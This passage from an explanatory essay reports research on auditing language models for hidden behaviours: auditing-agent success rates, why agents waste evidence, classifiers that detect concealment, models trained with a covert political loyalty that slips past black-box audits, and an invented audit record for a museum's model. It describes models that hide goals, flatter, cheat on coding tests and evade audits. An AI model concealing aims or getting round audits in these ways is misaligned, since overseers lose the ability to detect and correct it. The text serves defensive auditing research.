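| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that runs prepared scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefills, in batches | 51.6% |
| The user's turn, in batches | 53.2% |
| Plain text, in batches | 58.0% |

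In the batch versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent gets all the results at once. Batching made a large difference even though the underlying techniques were the same.

How the team trained the models mattered even more. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents and then had supervised fine-tuning against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and then had KTO. On this harder group, nine of the twelve extra tools made the agent less successful, and the most helpful one added only 2.1 percentage points.

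Results for the best tool, plain text in batches, show a similar gap. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which leaves an average of about 31% for the two groups trained on conversations. Nobody knows which group is most like a commercial model that has picked up an unwanted aim by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of model.

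How much reassurance a clean audit gives depends on these success rates. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never flags a model without one. If the method finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean result should lower the auditor's estimate to about 30%. If it finds only 22%, the estimate should fall to about 44%.

Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditing agent would report one in a model that has none. With ten predictions, the agent could also be right by luck, since "flatters the user" is a natural guess about any chatbot. An auditor who uses such an agent should also run it on the original Llama to see how often the same predictions come up.

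The figures above come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's good reply should have been, and the models learned to generate the user's next message after their own replies. The team retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Shenoy and colleagues tested the earlier models when they reported a 59% success rate for their adapter and 53% for the next best tool, so their 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% in the table. The confession rates after KTO that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026 also appear to come from the earlier models.

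An auditor with another model to compare against may do better, at least on the document-trained models. One of the two comparison methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* can use a model with a safety prompt as its reference instead of the original model, which would suit an outside auditor.

### Why useful evidence often didn't help

The agent failed to use good evidence from several tools. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they examined the agent's runs to find the causes.

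The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, it never tried it. When it had prefills, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of a prefill. The batch tools avoided much of this by generating varied prompts automatically.

Some tools distracted the agent. When it could read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue theories taken from the summaries, such as the idea that the model wanted to preserve itself. The agent then missed behaviours that it usually found by chatting. It identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs without Petri but only 37 of 64 with it. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

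The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right theory. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder correctly showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was its hidden behaviour, but the agent concluded the model was flattering the user.

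When the agent did follow up a clue, its results sometimes improved greatly. One of the models trained on documents argued against AI regulation, but only when a user discussed particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. Another model flattered Anthropic researchers. When the agent had it write batches of user messages, many of the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, which exposed the flattery.

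A more capable agent would probably waste less evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. Running the same agent more often helps less than one might hope. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found a model's hidden goal only 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early theories. Pooling the findings of many copies raised this to 42%. Just four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so either the copies tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step often failed to pick out the right answer.

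### Detecting that a model is hiding something

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could start by asking whether the model is hiding anything. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok and colleagues tried to answer this from short stories unrelated to the hidden subject. Their models had been either trained or instructed in context to hide what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. As described earlier, their classifier easily recognised the models trained to conceal.

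Instructed concealment was hard to detect even when the researchers trained the classifier on stories from the same model it would later judge, an advantage a real auditor usually wouldn't have. On models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right at most 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, its accuracy fell to chance and it gave the same answer for every story. Using a classifier up to 70 times larger didn't help.

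This failure above 70 billion parameters applies only to instructed concealment. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models, the classifier recognised trained concealers at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. That is encouraging for audits of concealment training, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would work on larger models.

People did only moderately well. Ten computer science students studied labelled examples from an 8-billion-parameter model and then judged new ones. They were right 64% of the time about instructed concealment and 70% of the time about trained concealment, but they often disagreed about the same story. For instructed concealment, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

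False alarms are a problem too. Ashok and colleagues also tried an older lie-detection method that looks for a pattern in a model's answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. It classified the ordinary Llama 3 70B as a concealer.

A positive result from a reliable detector would give an auditor reason to keep looking, but the auditor still wouldn't know the secret. For a large model that may have a secrecy instruction, a negative result from this classifier provides no reassurance. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors the weights so that they can run the model without anyone else's hidden instructions in the context.

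### What the auditor already knows

The same tests can succeed or fail depending on what the auditor knows beforehand. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured this with models that they had trained to favour one politician covertly in narrow circumstances. They wrote five versions of their tests for auditors with different amounts of knowledge:

| The auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty, in any fixed test |
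|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the circumstances | Up to 17% |
| Both | Not comparable, because the test gives the answer away |

Untrained models produced no false positives in the fixed tests, which included direct questions, prefills and having the model write the user's turn. The best result, 17%, was 5 replies out of 30, so the true rate for that test could plausibly be about 7% to 34%. Even a test with no leaks in 30 replies would allow a true rate of up to 9.5% if the replies were independent, and they may not be, because they came from only ten prompts.

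An auditor who doesn't know the politician could try every possible politician in every possible circumstance. With 50 of each, there would be 2,500 combinations. At 20 conversations per combination, the auditor would need 50,000 conversations, plus another 50,000 with an untrained model as a control.

An auditor that knows everything asks very leading questions, so the audit must include an untrained control. When Petri ran conversations with full knowledge, the smallest trained model showed the disloyal behaviour in 40% of runs, and the untrained version of that model appeared to show it in 70%.

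The museum's staff know their secret, so they can test for it directly. An outside auditor who knows only that the model might be hiding something would be much less likely to find the same leak. An audit report should therefore state what the auditor knew. Knowing this secret doesn't help the staff find others they never suspected, such as a behaviour their model picked up from the public model they started with.

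### An audit record for the museum's model

The record below shows how the museum could set out an audit of the model it has now. All its results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Secret | Whether the painting in Room 4 is a copy or the original; stored in the weights |
| Observer | An undecided visitor who sends at most 100 messages through the public chat and sees only the text of the replies |
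| Claim | The visitor has at most a 60% chance of guessing correctly |
| Permitted exception | Visitors may learn that the model doesn't discuss authenticity |
| Auditor's knowledge | The secret, the training records and the concealment examples |
| Controls | Five copy models and five original models, with the same concealment training |
| Check on the reader | Software found all 50 revealing replies that the auditor had planted |

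The auditor tested three channels. The last column gives the chance that a visitor who used all 100 messages on one channel would guess correctly. For the first two channels, this chance is an upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Channel | Test | Result | Visitor's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 3,000 different questions from past visitors, each put once to the museum's model | No reply revealed the secret | At most 55% |
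| Length of café replies | 4,000 replies from each of the ten models | 50.6% long from copy models, 50.1% from originals | At most 58% |
| The word "copy" in replies about reprinting tickets | 1,000 replies from each of the ten models | Used in 71% of replies from copy models, 84% from originals | About 94% |

The limit for direct answers comes from the sampling bound. If the model revealed the secret in 0.1% of replies, a visitor who read 100 replies would have a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once and would otherwise have to guess. Overall, the visitor would be right about 55% of the time. The limit applies only to questions like those that past visitors asked.

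For the café replies, the auditor calculated the uncertainty from the ten models' separate averages. The measured difference was 0.5 percentage points, but the true difference could be as large as 1.9 points. At 1.9 points, a visitor who counted long replies would be right about 58% of the time, which is still within the claim.

The ticket replies contradict the claim. All five copy models used the word "copy" less often than all five originals. If the records made no difference, a split this clean would happen by chance once in 126 times. Allowing for the three tests, the chance of a false alarm this strong is still about 2.4%.

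The record also has to list what the auditor left out:

- A visitor could use several channels that the auditor didn't test. These include messages in other languages, long conversations in which one reply affects the next, and unrelated requests such as children's stories.
- The claim doesn't cover people with other kinds of access. Someone on the museum's Wi-Fi could study packet sizes, and someone with the weights could use prefills, have the model write the visitor's messages, or read the activations.

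The auditor can report that a leak exists and that the model doesn't meet the museum's claim. If the ticket replies had also been within the limit, the auditor could have reported only that they found no leak large enough to contradict the claim in these three tests. The report would still have listed the untested channels as open questions.

The museum could train the model to use "copy" normally in ticket replies and then repeat the audit, but another ordinary word might still reveal the secret. Retraining without the authenticity records would be safer, and the auditor would then mainly need to check that nothing in the training data depends on those records.
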